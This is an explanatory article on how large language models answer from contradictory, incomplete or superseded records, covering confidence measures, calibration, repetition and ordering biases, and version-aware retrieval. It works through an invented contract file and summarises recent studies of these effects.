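# How large language models handle inconsistent, incomplete and multi-version records, and why their answers sound certain

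## The records, the answer and four meanings of confidence

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes some text and produces words that are likely to follow it. People use LLMs to answer questions about collections of documents, summarise them and sort them into categories. A record is any document or entry in a collection, such as a letter, a contract, a clinical note or a row in a database. Records often disagree, leave things out or exist in several versions. The model tends to return one fluent answer anyway, and the reader may have no way to tell that anything was wrong with the records.

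### Three faults and an invented file

Two records contradict each other when their statements about the same thing cannot both be true. A superseded version is a once-valid record that a later one has replaced. A gap is information that the task needs but that is missing from the text supplied to the model. These can be hard to tell apart, because whether two records contradict each other may depend on their dates, and whether one has replaced the other may depend on a missing page.

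The following file is invented, and it has all of these faults at once. A company buys parts from a supplier, and someone asks a model how much notice the company must give to end the arrangement. The file holds five records:

1. A supply contract from 2023, with a notice period of 30 days.
2. An amendment from 2024, with a notice period of 60 days. Its signature page is missing.
3. A later email in which the writer quotes 30 days.
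4. Another later email, again quoting 30 days.
5. An invoice, which is silent on notice.

The right answer is that the notice period is 30 or 60 days, depending on whether the parties signed the amendment, and that the file does not show whether they did. If they signed, the 30-day clause is superseded and both emails are wrong; otherwise the clause still stands. The emails are weaker evidence than two independent sources would be, because both writers may have copied the figure from the 2023 contract.

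The best measurement of how often real collections contradict themselves comes from Wikipedia. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition of 1 November 2024. Their program, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradict each fact. It flagged 44 of the 700, and manual checks confirmed 23. This rate of 3.3% (99% interval 1.6% to 5.0%) is a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

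Many of the contradictions are small. In a separate set of 331 confirmed cases, Semnani and colleagues classed 54.7% as numerical, and 23.0% of the whole set involved a difference of one unit. In a larger discrepancy, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which makes him 34. The team also examined AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one answer each, and found that 4.0% of the answers contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. That figure is probably closer to what a person asking questions would encounter.

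These findings don't transfer directly to a contract archive or a hospital's notes, which Semnani and colleagues did not study. A collection that keeps its drafts and old versions on purpose may well be more inconsistent. In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling cite NewsEdits, a news collection with 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles, an average of nearly four per article.

### From the file to one answer

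The model works from its context, which is the text it receives along with the question or instruction. Records commonly get into the context in one of two ways. If the file is small, the user can paste in all of it. If the collection is large, a system first searches for relevant passages and copies only those into the context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search usually converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, where similar meanings are close together, and selects the passages nearest to the question. In the invented file, if the search finds the contract and the two emails but misses the amendment, the context won't contain the contradiction.

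The model then builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to express confidence, applies it in this form to a set of candidate tokens:

q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Here f_i is the score of token i and q_i is its probability. Suppose the answer so far is "The notice period is", and "30" scores 2.0, "60" scores 1.0 and every other token scores far lower. These scores are invented too. Since exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(1.0) is about 2.72, "30" gets a probability of about 0.73 and "60" gets about 0.27.

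Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which here is "30". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after dividing the scores by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "30" rises from 0.73 to 0.81. Either way, a single token is added to the text, the model takes the longer text as its new input, and the process repeats. The reader sees "30" but not the 0.27 probability that the model gave to "60".

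The arithmetic also allows a model to continue with "either 30 or 60 days, depending on the amendment", since "either" is a token like any other. Whether it does depends on how probable training has made that kind of sentence.

### An accurate citation can still mislead

Suppose the model answers that the notice period is 90 days, which no record supports. That answer is a hallucination. In work with records, the term means a statement in the output that the supplied records do not support.

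Now suppose the model answers "The notice period is 30 days" and cites the 2023 contract. The citation is accurate, and three of the five records agree with the answer, but it is misleading because it omits the amendment. Kurfalı and Östling use the term conflict blindness for cases where the context contains incompatible evidence and the model returns a single answer without revealing the conflict. Answering "60 days" and citing the amendment would also be conflict-blind. In their tests with planted contradictions, a single answer was by far the most common result.

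A checker who looks only for a record that supports the statement will catch "90 days" but pass both "30 days" and "60 days". To catch those, the checker also has to look for records that contradict the statement.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose instead that "hallucination" should mean only a confident error, which is incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification. They are mainly concerned with models that answer factual questions from memory, where there is a known truth to compare with. Applied to the invented file, their definition makes "30 days" a hallucination if the parties signed the amendment and a correct answer if they did not, although the text is the same in both cases. Someone who has only the file cannot apply that test, but can use the less ambitious definition by records.

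### Four things called confidence

When someone says a model was "confident" in an answer, they may mean any of four things, and the same answer can be confident in one sense but not in another. The values in the last column are invented.

| Meaning | Where it comes from | For the answer "30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | The phrasing of the answer, flat or hedged | "The notice period is 30 days." No hedge |
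| Token probability | The probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens | 0.98 |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model produces about its own answer | 95% |
| Sampling agreement | The share of repeated answers that give the most frequent answer | 7 of 10 |

The token probability of 0.98 is higher than the 0.73 in the earlier calculation because of the text that comes before the number. If the model has already written that both later emails confirm the original term, "30" is close to certain as the next token. In three of the ten runs, the model instead opened with a sentence about the amendment and ended at 60. So the probability of the final number can be very high even though the answer varies from run to run. None of the four values gives the chance that the parties signed.

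Assertive wording is the only one of these that every reader sees. It can vary within a sentence, as in an example from *MetaFaith* (2025), "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", where the first statement is firm and the second is hedged. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses each hedge consistently, so that "perhaps", for example, always goes with the same level of agreement between repeated answers. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, they measured how consistently repeated answers supported the sentences containing each hedge, and averaged the results by hedge. With GPT-5, the averages from one dataset were off by 0.11 on new questions from that dataset and by 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini-3.1-Pro did better on this measure (0.08 and 0.12), but its hedges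 all corresponded to nearly the same level of consistency, so a reader would learn little from its choice of hedge.

Token probability, which sounds like the most objective of the four, depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured the probability of each answer three times, changing only the text before it. The mean token probability was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them.

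*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) also points out that token probabilities describe the next token, not the total probability of all the ways to give a valid answer. "30 days", "thirty days" and "one month's notice" each get part of the probability, though a reader would take them as roughly the same answer. Many users cannot get token probabilities at all. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves OpenAI's GPT models as the only leading closed family that still offers them across several releases.

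Stated confidence, which a model gives when asked, reflects more than the token probabilities of its answer. In experiments on the open model Gemma, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces it to internal activity just after the answer, which carries information that no summary of those probabilities contains. This extra information does not necessarily make stated confidence accurate. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave hard ten-option questions to five open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, which answered between 16% and 29% correctly. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and token probability by 25 to 60 points. On easier tests, stated confidence and token probability matched accuracy about equally well.

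A model's stated confidence also changes with how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They then let the same models either answer or pass, with a right answer earning one point and a wrong one losing two. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. In this study, stated confidence had almost no correlation with how often a model's sampled answers agreed or with signals from inside the models (a pooled correlation of 0.086, where 1 would be perfect).

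These models are small, and the leading ones don't necessarily behave as badly. Hsiao had larger models judge the quality of texts, but first warned them in the prompt about overconfidence and had them argue both sides. With recent models, the confidence numbers they stated became considerably more useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error, a measure explained below, fell from 8.9% to 3.8% on a set of tasks that involve judging whether a text is faithful to its source.

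Sampling agreement is measured by asking a model the same question several times, so it needs no access to the model's internals. van Buuren asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times and took the share of the most frequent answer. (A related measure, response entropy, captures how widely all the answers are spread.) High agreement does not show that an answer is correct. One of his questions asks what AFC stands for, and the accompanying paragraph about American football makes clear that it is the American Football Conference. Without the paragraph, the model settled on the Asian Football Confederation, with an agreement score of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.

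### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

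ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.30. If it gives another 100 with 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gap is 0.05. Each bin holds half of the 200 answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help a person decide which answers to check. Of these 200 answers, 115 (57.5%) are right, so if the model gave every answer a confidence of 57.5%, its ECE would be zero. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. They use the term discrimination for a confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which a constant score lacks. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen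 right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. The original scores of 90% and 60% have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than a constant score's 0.5.

In real data, too, a signal can be better on one of these two qualities and worse on the other. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement was about twice as good at separating answers that were likely to be right from those that were not. Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because, after adjustment, it stayed near the average success rate.

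ECE and AUROC also require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which is the hard part when records contradict each other. A grader whose answer key comes from the 2023 contract marks "30 days" as right, and the model's 95% confidence looks nearly perfect. A grader whose key comes from the 2024 amendment marks the same answer wrong, and the same 95% looks seriously overconfident. A grader who has read the whole file would mark both "30 days" and "60 days" wrong.

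## Contradictory records: how a model settles on one statement

When a model gives a single answer from contradictory records, its choice depends partly on features that have little to do with the truth, such as how often a statement appears and its position in the context. Researchers measure this by inserting contradictions into a text and changing one feature at a time.

### Three capitals for one country

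Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, adapted an older test in which the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to find it. They hid three contradictory needles in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. Each needle gave a different name, Fyrundell, Zequarith or Dralveth, for the capital of Xaltruvia, a country they had made up. Since Xaltruvia doesn't exist, no answer was right, and a model could not fall back on what it had learned in training. Other versions asked about a treaty or a biological genus, with the same three names as possible answers.

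Kurfalı and Östling varied how many times each of the three sentences appeared (once, twice or five times), their order, their position in the text, the distance between them, and whether the surrounding article was on the same subject as the question. They ran the full experiment on eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

Across the ten models, 82.6% of the written answers gave a single name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and in 3.1% the model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. In a pilot with 50 texts, two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one name. Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the main experiment, partly to save money, so the 82.6% figure comes mostly from small models and excludes the two that handled the task best.

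### How much repetition counts

The effects in this experiment are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when one condition changes:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds with the change / odds without it

If three names are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/3, or odds of 0.5. The odds ratio for a name that appears five times instead of once was 2.34 with Llama-3.3-70B, which raises the odds to 1.17 and the probability to 54%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 63.05, which raises the odds to about 31.5 and the probability to 97%.

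Those two figures come from the probabilities that the models assigned to each name. Kurfalı and Östling also had the models write out their answers, then recalculated the ratios using only the answers that gave a single name.

| Model | Odds ratio for five repetitions, from token probabilities | The same, from written answers | Written answers with a single name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.05 | 89.37 | 76.9% |
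| Gemma-2-9B | 25.89 | 181.01 | 98.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.19 | 92.45 | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.29 | 62.62 | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.00 | 5.88 | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.66 | 9.63 | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.64 | 18.89 | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.34 | 138.50 | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not available | 28.39 | 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | not available | 9.96 | 97.0% |

Repetition helped in every model, but the size of the effect is much less well established than its direction. Llama-3.3-70B appears almost unaffected in one column and has the second-highest value in the next. The two methods picked the same name only 67.9% of the time. The ratios also apply only to one baseline arrangement, in which the repeated name comes first of the three, at the start of an unrelated text. When the three names are spread evenly through the text, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B falls from 63 to about 20.

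The effect also occurs with familiar names. In a test with four of the models, the planted sentences named France, Sweden or Italy as the winner of the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest. Five repetitions multiplied the odds by between 9.72 (GPT-4.1-nano) and 56.09 (Llama-3.2-3B).

In the invented contract file from the previous section, "30 days" appears three times (in the contract and both emails) and "60 days" once. The experiment did not test exactly three mentions against one, but a single extra mention of a statement raised its odds in all eight open models, by a factor of 3.3 to 26. These models would therefore probably lean towards 30 days whether or not the parties signed the amendment, even though the emails add little independent evidence.

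### Position and wording

In this literature, "recency" means that a statement comes late in the text, not that it has a later date. Kurfalı and Östling list recency among the biases in their abstract, but their detailed results don't support a general rule. In the baseline arrangement, the odds of choosing the third name relative to the first were 6.23 with Qwen2.5-32B and 0.12 with both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the names were spaced apart near the end of the text, Gemma-2-27B chose the last one 96% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 80.2% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B showed little positional bias in any layout. Putting the most important record last may therefore give it more weight with some models but not others.

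The spelling of a name also affected which statement a model favoured. With Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of choosing Zequarith as the capital were only 0.08 times those of choosing Dralveth, although neither name had any Google hits. The preference also depended on what was being named. Qwen2.5-32B favoured Dralveth over Zequarith as the name of a capital, but had little preference between them as the name of a treaty. It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary values such as "30" and "60", but it means a model can favour one of two equally supported statements for no reason a reader would recognise.

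An explanation alongside the answer doesn't necessarily help. In one pair of examples, Qwen2.5-32B mentioned the conflict and gave a reason for its choice, but it chose the latest statement in one arrangement of the text and the most repeated statement in the other. Either reason sounds sensible to a reader who sees only that answer.

### When the question asks only for a name

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the test with news articles, newer models and two conflicting statements instead of three. In one example, two articles in different languages disagree about the original lead vocalist of an invented band: one names him as John Delcroft and the other as John Ashwren. Each of 12 models answered 2,400 questions about such texts at each text length.

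The newest model, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, gave both names in none of its 2,400 answers for texts of about 1,000 words, and in 13 of 2,400 for texts of about 25,000 words. No model gave both names more than 23 times at either length. Some of the small models had trouble finding the planted sentences in the long texts (Yi-1.5-9B gave neither name in 1,316 cases). GPT-5.2 could find the information, since it gave neither name only twice, but it nearly always gave just one.

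These numbers probably make GPT-5.2 look worse than it is. Every question ended with the instruction "Answer with only the full name", which ruled out giving a second name or a warning. Models that can reason in writing before they answer also ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

Östling and Kurfalı reran some of the tests without the instruction to check its effect. On texts of 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 answers (37%), compared with 2 for the same questions with the instruction. Some of these questions used texts in a single language. The much smaller GPT-5-nano gave both names in 367 answers without the instruction and 1 with it.

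Most contradictions still went unmentioned, as Östling and Kurfalı stress, but the rise from 2 to 1,113 means that the instruction was responsible for a large part of the original result. This matters in practice because a lot of software requests only a value from a model, for example to fill a database field. If the question about the contract file ends with "reply with the number of days only", even a model that would otherwise have mentioned the amendment may return "30".

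The 37% may not hold for larger collections. Östling and Kurfalı did not rerun GPT-5.2 on the long texts, and GPT-5-nano's count fell from 367 to 12 out of 3,000 when the text grew from 1,000 to 25,000 words. They also did not test higher reasoning settings, and they acknowledge that more reasoning might change how the strongest models behave. The result describes GPT-5.2 with about as little reasoning as its settings allow, so it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for systems of late 2026.

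Östling and Kurfalı mainly wanted to see whether language affects which statement a model chooses. They made pairs of texts that were identical except that the two planted statements, and the articles around them, swapped languages. If the model switched its answer to stay with the same language, they counted a win for that language. Language decided the outcome in fewer than 10% of cases, but in those cases the pattern was strong. In the long texts, GPT-5-mini favoured English over Russian 93 times and the reverse 4 times. Across the 12 models, Russian lost to each of the other four languages (Chinese, English, German and Turkish).

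Poor reading of Russian doesn't explain this, since the models had no comparable trouble finding facts in texts entirely in Russian. The language of the question mattered too. In cases where language decided the answer, GPT-5.2 chose the Russian statement 67% of the time if the question was in Russian and between 9% and 20% of the time if it was in another language. Two colleagues who ask about the notice period in the same bilingual contract file, each in their own language, could therefore get different answers.

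### Sources and repeated text

A person comparing contradictory records would normally want to know who wrote them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models take this into account. They made pairs of small tables about invented people, buildings and events, in which a single value differed, such as a person's nationality. Then they asked 13 open models which value was right, first without naming any sources and then with an invented source above each table. Their measure is the change in the probability of answer A:

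source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

The subtraction removes any bias towards A that the model had before it was given the sources. Schuster and colleagues also presented each pair of tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second table.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Many people would rank the sources in roughly this order if they knew nothing else about them, though an individual is sometimes right when an agency is wrong.

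Repetition overturned this ranking. When two social media users each had their own copy of the same table, and a government agency had one table that contradicted them, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. Two further tests suggest that the models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it. When Schuster and colleagues named both users above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government version. When they showed the same table twice under one user's name, the shift was 30.0 points.

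This is close to the situation in the contract file. The amendment is a more formal record than an email, which should count in its favour, but the emails add two more mentions of the other figure. The test with one table and two names suggests that merging the emails into a single entry, such as "two later emails quote 30 days", would make at least these models less likely to answer 30. Schuster and colleagues point out, though, that duplicates are harder to remove in a real collection than in their tables, and that removing them without considering their sources can be wrong.

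Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to keep its answer probabilities with a repeated table close to its original probabilities without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a comparison between a government source and no source, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. This result covers only one small model and one kind of table, so it is a proof of concept.

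All of these tests forced the model to pick one of two values, without any written reasoning. Schuster and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is surely the right choice when two tables disagree and neither has a source. Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59.4%, but eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10%.

### The same two documents in reverse order

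The experiments so far used invented facts. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) used 920 real yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The study gave six open models (4 to 14 billion parameters) each question with no page, one page or both, and measured the probabilities they assigned to YES and NO. Confidence here means the higher of the two. The table shows averages over the six models, with expected calibration error (ECE) as defined in the previous section.

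| Pages in the context | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Given only the incorrect page, the models got most questions wrong but remained confident, and their ECE was eight times as high as with only the correct page (Han and colleagues call this a sevenfold increase). Their confidence also didn't help identify the errors, with an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than chance. A model is in the same position when a search returns only one side of a disagreement.

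When both pages were present, all six models were more accurate with the correct page first. The gap averaged 11.1 percentage points and ranged from 19.3 for Phi-4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to be chance. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. This first-page advantage is compatible with Kurfalı and Östling's finding that position has no uniform effect, because their task was very different. It used three short sentences in a long text, while this one used two whole web pages and a yes-or-no question. The order in which a search system returns passages may therefore determine which side of a contradiction a model accepts.

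The models' confidence did little to reveal this. Adding the incorrect page to the correct one lowered average confidence by only about five or six percentage points. For example, when asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered YES with the correct page first and NO with the incorrect page first, each time with a probability that rounds to 1.000. A user who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that page order had decided it.

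Han and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict which answers were wrong despite high confidence. They combined its score with the model's own confidence to choose which questions the model should answer. When the incorrect page came first and the model answered only about a quarter of the questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 14.4 points over selecting by confidence alone. However, they trained the program separately for each arrangement of pages, on examples with known answers. Someone using a real system doesn't know whether the incorrect page came first, so the improvement in practice could well be smaller.

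### When the contradiction is the task

Models do better when someone asks them to look for disagreement, and the prompts for this are quite unlike ordinary questions. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), for instance, one prompt contains a list of suspect sentences and an instruction to identify all the inconsistent ones. A stricter version adds "You must output at least 1 sentence", which creates the opposite problem to "Answer with only the full name". If none of the sentences is inconsistent, the model has to flag a consistent one to obey.

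*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on real web pages. Its dataset, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 pages each, and 57.2% of the questions have pages that contradict each other. One question is whether people should avoid dairy products when they have a cold. Some pages say yes, because milk may increase mucus, and others say no, because milk can soothe a sore throat.

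Yuan and colleagues gave each model five of the pages for a question and told it how many different answers they contained. The model had to group the pages by answer, state each answer and list the reasons. A score of 1 means a perfect match with the answer key, which GPT-4o drafted and people checked. Five volunteers did the same task on 150 questions.

| | Grouping the pages | Stating the answers | Giving the reasons | Valid groupings |
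|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| Human volunteers | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

The volunteers scored higher on every measure, but some of the gap comes from formatting errors. A grouping was invalid, and scored zero, if the model left out a page, used one twice or invented one. Counting only valid groupings raises GPT-4.1's score to about 0.61, much closer to the volunteers' 0.691, assuming the published average includes the zeros. The scores for answers and reasons depend on matching keywords, so a correct answer in different words can score zero. This may be why even the volunteers scored only 0.510 for stating the answers.

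GPT-4.1 grouped the pages better when they contradicted each other (0.51) than when they did not (0.40). Yuan and colleagues suggest that clearly opposed answers are easier to separate than answers that differ only slightly. The model's score for stating the answers fell from 0.48 when there were two to 0.32 when there were four. ConfRAG makes the task easier than ordinary use in one important way, because telling a model that the pages contain two answers alerts it to look for a difference.

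Östling and Kurfalı cite *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) on contradictions that a model has to find without such a hint. According to Östling and Kurfalı, the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions. When the models searched for contradictions that occur naturally within documents, about half of those they reported were real. The models were explicitly told to look for contradictions and also reasoned in writing before they answered, so the results don't show how much of the improvement over ordinary questions comes from the instruction and how much from the reasoning.

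For the contract file, asking whether the records agree on the notice period is clearly better than asking only what it is. But a reply that they agree isn't strong evidence, because a model with a detection rate of 60% would miss two contradictions in every five.

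## Several versions of one document: how superseded text reaches the answer

An old version of a document and its replacement can both be right, each for its own period, whereas when two records contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If the parties in the invented contract file signed the 2024 amendment, the notice period was 30 days before the change took effect and 60 days afterwards. The answer therefore depends on the date the question is about and on whether the change took effect. Someone who asks what the notice period was in December 2023 should be told 30 days, whether or not anyone signed the amendment a year later.

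People choose between versions of a document with a rule of precedence, such as "the latest signed version applies". A model has no such rule unless someone puts it in the prompt, and in a RAG system the dates and signatures needed to apply it may disappear before the text reaches the model.

### How the 60-day clause can lose

A RAG system usually cuts documents into short passages before it stores them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) used passages of 512 tokens, somewhat less than a page of dense text. A contract normally has its date on the first page, its signatures on the last and its notice clause somewhere in between. Unless the system copies the date onto every passage, it stores one passage that gives 30 days' notice and another that gives 60, with nothing to show which came first. The passage with the clause also looks the same whether or not the signature page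 is missing.

The system then compares the embeddings of the question and each passage (the lists of numbers that it uses for searching), usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage, and a value near 1 means they are very similar. The two notice clauses share almost all their words, and the question "How much notice must we give?" contains neither number, so both clauses should get nearly the same score. Xu (2026) makes this point in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* with the same example, a policy that changes from 30 days to 60, but does not measure the effect.

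González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, measured something close to it. They asked the same 25 questions of four small collections, one of which paired each correct document with a copy containing planted errors. This collection had the highest average similarity between questions and retrieved passages (0.884) but the lowest average score for agreement between answers and passages (0.878, compared with 0.984 for the clean collection). A high similarity score means that a passage is about the right subject, so an outdated passage can score as high as a current one.

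Next, the search returns the few passages with the highest scores. For the contract file, these might include the 2023 clause, the 2024 clause or both, though the two emails could take their places. If the search misses the 2024 clause, the model can't see that the term changed. If it returns both clauses without their dates, the model sees a contradiction but can't tell which clause is later, and the emails' repetition of "30 days" may lead it to choose that answer.

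Huwiler and colleagues give an example from the manuals of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. They asked a question-answering system about the status of one function in version 23.11.0. A plain search returned a passage from that version, which lists the function as a release candidate, and one from version 22.14.0, which lists it as in early development. The system failed to give the correct answer even though the right passage was in its context.

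### Searching within the right version

Huwiler and colleagues built VersionRAG to prevent this by recording versions before anyone asks a question. A language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts its title and version. The system groups the versions of each document, puts them in order and attaches the version number to every passage. It also compares consecutive versions line by line and describes each change. It stores all of this in a graph, a network of linked entries, where each version links to the next.

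A model classifies each question as being about content, which versions exist, or what changed. For a question about the content of version 23.11.0, the system searches only passages from that version. For a question about a change, it searches the stored changes.

The test set has 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. These are the numbers of correct answers with the largest model tested, DeepSeek-R1 70B, worked out from the published percentages:

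| Type of question | Questions | Plain RAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, no particular version needed | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| Changes listed in a changelog | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Changes not listed anywhere | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 90 |

Xu quotes the 58% and 90% as accuracy on version-sensitive questions, and the abstract of *VersionRAG* describes the 58% the same way. Both figures cover all 100 questions, including 40 for which versions hardly matter. On the other 60, plain RAG answered 23 correctly (38%) and VersionRAG 54 (90%), so the quoted figures understate the improvement.

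But the improvement depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3 8B, the total rose only from 47 to 55, and both systems answered 8 of the 20 questions about a named version. This model put 24% of the questions in the wrong category, compared with 8% for DeepSeek-R1 70B. Mistakes in building the graph also carry over into later answers. When Llama 3 8B built the graph and DeepSeek-R1 70B answered the questions, the total was 74.

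These numbers are rough because they come from only 100 questions, all about software. The task is also easier than the contract question, because a user who asks about version 23.11.0 has already named the version, whereas someone asking how much notice to give relies on the system to work out which one applies.

### When the dates are in the context

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that outdated text caused many errors even when a model was given the dates and told to prefer the newest text. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences in which a fact had changed. A language model then wrote a question about each change, with a current answer and an outdated one. They ended up with 96,124 questions and a search engine that holds both old and current articles.

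They tested three open models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt included the current date, the date on which each document was last modified and an instruction to prioritise the most current information. The search engine itself also ranked older documents lower. Each answer earned 1 point if it was right, 0 if the model expressed uncertainty and −1 if it was wrong or misleading:

score = (right answers − wrong answers) / all answers

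Llama-3.1-70B scored 51.7%, Llama-3.1-8B 40.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B 29.9%. If Llama-3.1-70B never expressed uncertainty, its score would mean about 76% of its answers were right and 24% wrong. Some errors occurred because the search missed the current text. But even when the search found it, outdated text alongside it reduced performance by at least 20%.

The models did worst when the search found only the outdated text. When it found no relevant passage, they tended to answer "Unknown" or "Unsure", but when it found an old passage, they often gave the old answer confidently. A model given only the old passage cannot tell from its date whether it has been replaced. These are 2024 models, and current ones may well follow the instruction more reliably.

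In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) report far lower scores on DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented company documents. One question is how much Lee's Market reduced food waste in the second quarter of 2024. The model gets five documents: a correct one, one with a wrong figure, one with an older figure and two that don't answer the question. Each document has a date, but none has a label such as "archived". In a harder version, the model gets ten documents, only one of which is correct.

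Three small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answered between 11% and 18% of the questions correctly when given five documents and between 7% and 11% when given ten. Something other than outdated text must also be lowering the scores, because three of the five documents contain a possible answer, and a model that copied the figure from one of those three at random would be right a third of the time. The grading may be one cause, since it compares each answer with a full sentence from the source, which can contain more than the question asks for.

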